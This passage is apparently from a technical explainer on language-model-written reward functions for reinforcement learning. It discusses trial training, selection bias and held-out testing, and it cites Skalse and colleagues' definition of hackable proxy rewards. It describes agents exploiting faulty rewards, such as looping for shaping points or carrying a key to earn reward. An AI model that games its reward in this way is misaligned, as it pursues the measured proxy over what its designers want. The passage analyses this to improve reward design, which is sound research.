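Trial training can test a generated reward, but a trial that is too short can make a good reward look bad. Wang and colleagues used short trials to decide how to revise each reward. In KeyCorridor, trials of 300 and 500 episodes led to final success rates of 49% and 40%, while trials of 800 episodes led to 100%. Each figure is an average over only three runs.

Automatic warnings can cause similar mistakes. If an agent earned an average of more than 0.5 points but succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, the software warned the language model that the agent might be exploiting the reward. This pattern also fits an agent halfway through learning the task. Without the warning, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, again over three runs.

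The running tasks have no point at which the robot succeeds, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even though returns were about 2,000. The language model therefore received a false warning in every round and removed useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the success test with one that checked for falling or stagnant returns. This stopped the false warnings, but the revised rewards still did no better than the first ones.

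### Why selection by task return works so well

After trial training, the search compares the programs by task return and keeps the best. The dish loop might earn hundreds of points in shaping reward, but it delivers no soup, so the search discards the program that encouraged it. Nobody has to find the loophole in the code, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Selection alone can raise success rates considerably. In the larger version of DoorKey, a single program from Haiku led to an average success rate of 58.3%. When Wang and colleagues generated three programs, tried each briefly and fully trained an agent on the best, the average rose to 92.3%. This is almost exactly what we would expect if 58.3% of programs worked and the rest failed completely, since the chance that at least one of three works would be $1 - 0.417^3 \approx 93\%$.

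However, the winning score is usually too high. Here is an invented example with four programs and one training run each:

| Program | Average return over many runs | Return in the single trial |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 160 |
| B | 170 | 185 |
| C | 160 | 205 |
| D | 150 | 140 |

The search selects C, with a measured return of 205. New teams trained on C would average 160, which is 45 points below that measurement and 20 points below what teams trained on A would average. The overestimate grows with the size of the search. If all programs are equally good and returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 30, the best of 16 programs scores about 53 points too high on average, and the best of 80 about 73 points.

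How serious this is depends on whether the differences come from the programs or from luck. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds. The choice of program explained 96% of the variation in DoorKey, 50% in KeyCorridor and 7% for Hopper, the one-legged robot. As a rough rule, a program that beats the average by 10 points in one run can be expected to beat it in a new run by about 9.6 points in DoorKey, 5 in KeyCorridor and 0.7 for Hopper. The estimates are uncertain (the range for KeyCorridor is 0 to 90%), but selecting programs from single runs seems sensible for DoorKey and close to random for Hopper.

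The remedy is to train new agents on the selected program with new seeds and report only those results. Urgun did this in the held-out scenarios with ten seeds. His search used a single seed for every trial and evaluation, so the language model may have adapted its programs to chance effects of that seed. This could have led the search to choose a weaker program, but it doesn't inflate the published results.

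### When the success measure is wrong or missing

Selection removes only the faults that lower the success measure. In Cramped Room, the program from Urgun and Gungor's second generation raised the task return from 180 to 188, but the average number of invalid deliveries per episode also rose, from 0.25 to 0.75. Eureka's success measure for pouring from a kettle can also miss faults, because it does not account for whether any water comes out.

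The designer may have no measure for selecting a partner with a particular style, or one that a person would enjoy working with. People can compare recordings, but a search with 80 programs would take a lot of their time. A language model can judge more recordings, but then the search will also favour programs that score well because of its mistakes.

Zero-shot coordination is easier to measure. A designer could train two separate teams on each program and select the program with the highest cross-play score, although this doubles the training. Both of Urgun's studies instead score teams that trained together, so their selected rewards could encourage conventions that a new partner doesn't know.

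Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study the general problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A *proxy* is a reward used in place of the true one. It is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Agreement about a few policies doesn't rule this out, as an invented example shows:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
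| Middle | 100 | 100 |
| Best | 200 | 300 |
| Best in 40% of episodes, worst in the rest | 80 | 120 |

The proxy and true rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But if a team switches from the middle policy to the mixture, its proxy return rises by 20 and its true return falls by 20.

Almost every proxy has this problem. The return is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each state. If the current policy takes every action at least occasionally, training can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the game allows. A shift $d$ changes the proxy return by $\tilde R \cdot d$ and the true return by $R \cdot d$. Some shift raises the proxy return and lowers the true return unless the two changes are always proportional with a positive factor, or one of them is always zero. When all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if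 it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates them all equally.

The result doesn't show how much an agent would lose, or whether training would ever lead to the harmful change. The mixture above loses 20 points, but an agent that moves straight from the middle policy to the best one gains on both measures. The result does show why a designer can't certify a shaping reward by checking that it agrees with the task reward on a handful of examples. It also applies to the success measure if that measure is a proxy for what people want.

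### New scenarios and human readers

Testing on held-out scenarios reveals when a reward works only in the kitchen where the search developed it. In Urgun's experiments, a reward from Eureka-style feedback did worse than the native shaping in one of the two held-out battles. This testing misses faults that are the same in every scenario. For example, if the task return doesn't account for blocking in any kitchen, testing in another kitchen won't reveal the problem.

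A scenario can be hidden from the search and still be familiar to the language model. Urgun's held-out kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, have been public since 2019, along with code that rewards intermediate steps. The model could also read the native shaping during the search, although the program it wrote wasn't allowed to call it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their models had seen MiniGrid's code in training. Neither study measures how much this familiarity helps. A direct test would compare a well-known game with a new one of similar difficulty, or with a copy with changed rules.

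Reading the code can reveal faults that none of the automatic checks test for. One of Haiku's first programs for DoorKey gave the agent 0.25 points for opening the door, but also 0.01 points for every step it carried the key before doing so. Carrying the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door. In a short trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. After three revisions, the program no longer rewarded carrying the key, and the agent's success rate reached 99% with full training.

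Other faults are harder to see because they depend on how several reward terms add up or on what the agent learns first. None of the studies above measures how many faults a careful reader finds, so there is little reason to treat human approval as a guarantee that a reward has no faults.

### How much the results vary

The same request can produce very different rewards. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on one DoorKey program with ten seeds, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With ten programs that Haiku wrote for the same task, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent the same request 50 times, asking for a program that predicts how a game behaves, and only 18 of the replies were exactly right. These programs are not rewards, but the result shows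 that the same request and seed can still produce different answers.

Revising the reward doesn't remove the variation in results. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 86.7% for their full method in KeyCorridor, averaged over ten runs. Five other sets of three to five runs in their paper, with the same default settings, averaged 35%, 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. These are all below 86.7%, so a designer who used the method once should expect a lower success rate.

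Success rates also depend on which language model is used. The next table shows each model's average success rate in percent when it received the full description of the game and a list of common mistakes to avoid.

| Model | DoorKey, first program | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first program | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
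| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

With a basic description, Haiku's first programs had reached only 58.3% and 31.2%, so better instructions may have helped about as much as revision did. Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons and lowered it in the sixth, but none of these differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku, a simple search that generated two programs, revised the better one twice and kept the best of the four did at least as well, reaching 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor.

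### Generated and hand-written rewards

Wang and colleagues also compared rewards that Haiku wrote using the basic description with rewards that people wrote and tuned. These are the success rates in percent for five of the nine grid worlds. In each of the other four, either almost every method succeeded or none got above 8%.

| Task | Task reward only | Hand-written | First generated program | Revised program |
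|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, larger version | 2 | 100 | 58 | 98 |
| KeyCorridor | 12 | 29 | 31 | 87 |
| UnlockPickup | 0 | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| FourRooms | 27 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| LavaGap | 64 | 63 | 38 | 54 |

The first generated program was much worse than the hand-written reward in DoorKey and LavaGap, and about as good elsewhere. After revision, the only large difference was in KeyCorridor, where the generated reward was better. The weakest of the smaller sets of runs reached 35%, compared with 29% for the hand-written reward. In FourRooms, agents did best with no shaping, so both the hand-written and the generated rewards made the task harder.

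Many of these faults also occur in hand-written rewards. The agent that walked in circles to collect 0.02 points a step behaved like the soccer robots that kept touching the ball. Rewarding an agent for carrying a key resembles the human designers' habit of judging each action separately. Confusing the left-turn action with another is probably more typical of a language model, since a person who writes a reward usually knows the controls.

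These results don't show whether people or language models design better rewards with the same effort. Wang and colleagues limited the language model to four programs per run, but they don't report how many versions the people tried. Eureka tried 400 programs per task but compared against a single expert reward. A fair test, which none of the studies discussed here runs, would give people and language models the same number of training runs, choose each side's best reward by the same rule and retrain agents on both rewards with new seeds.
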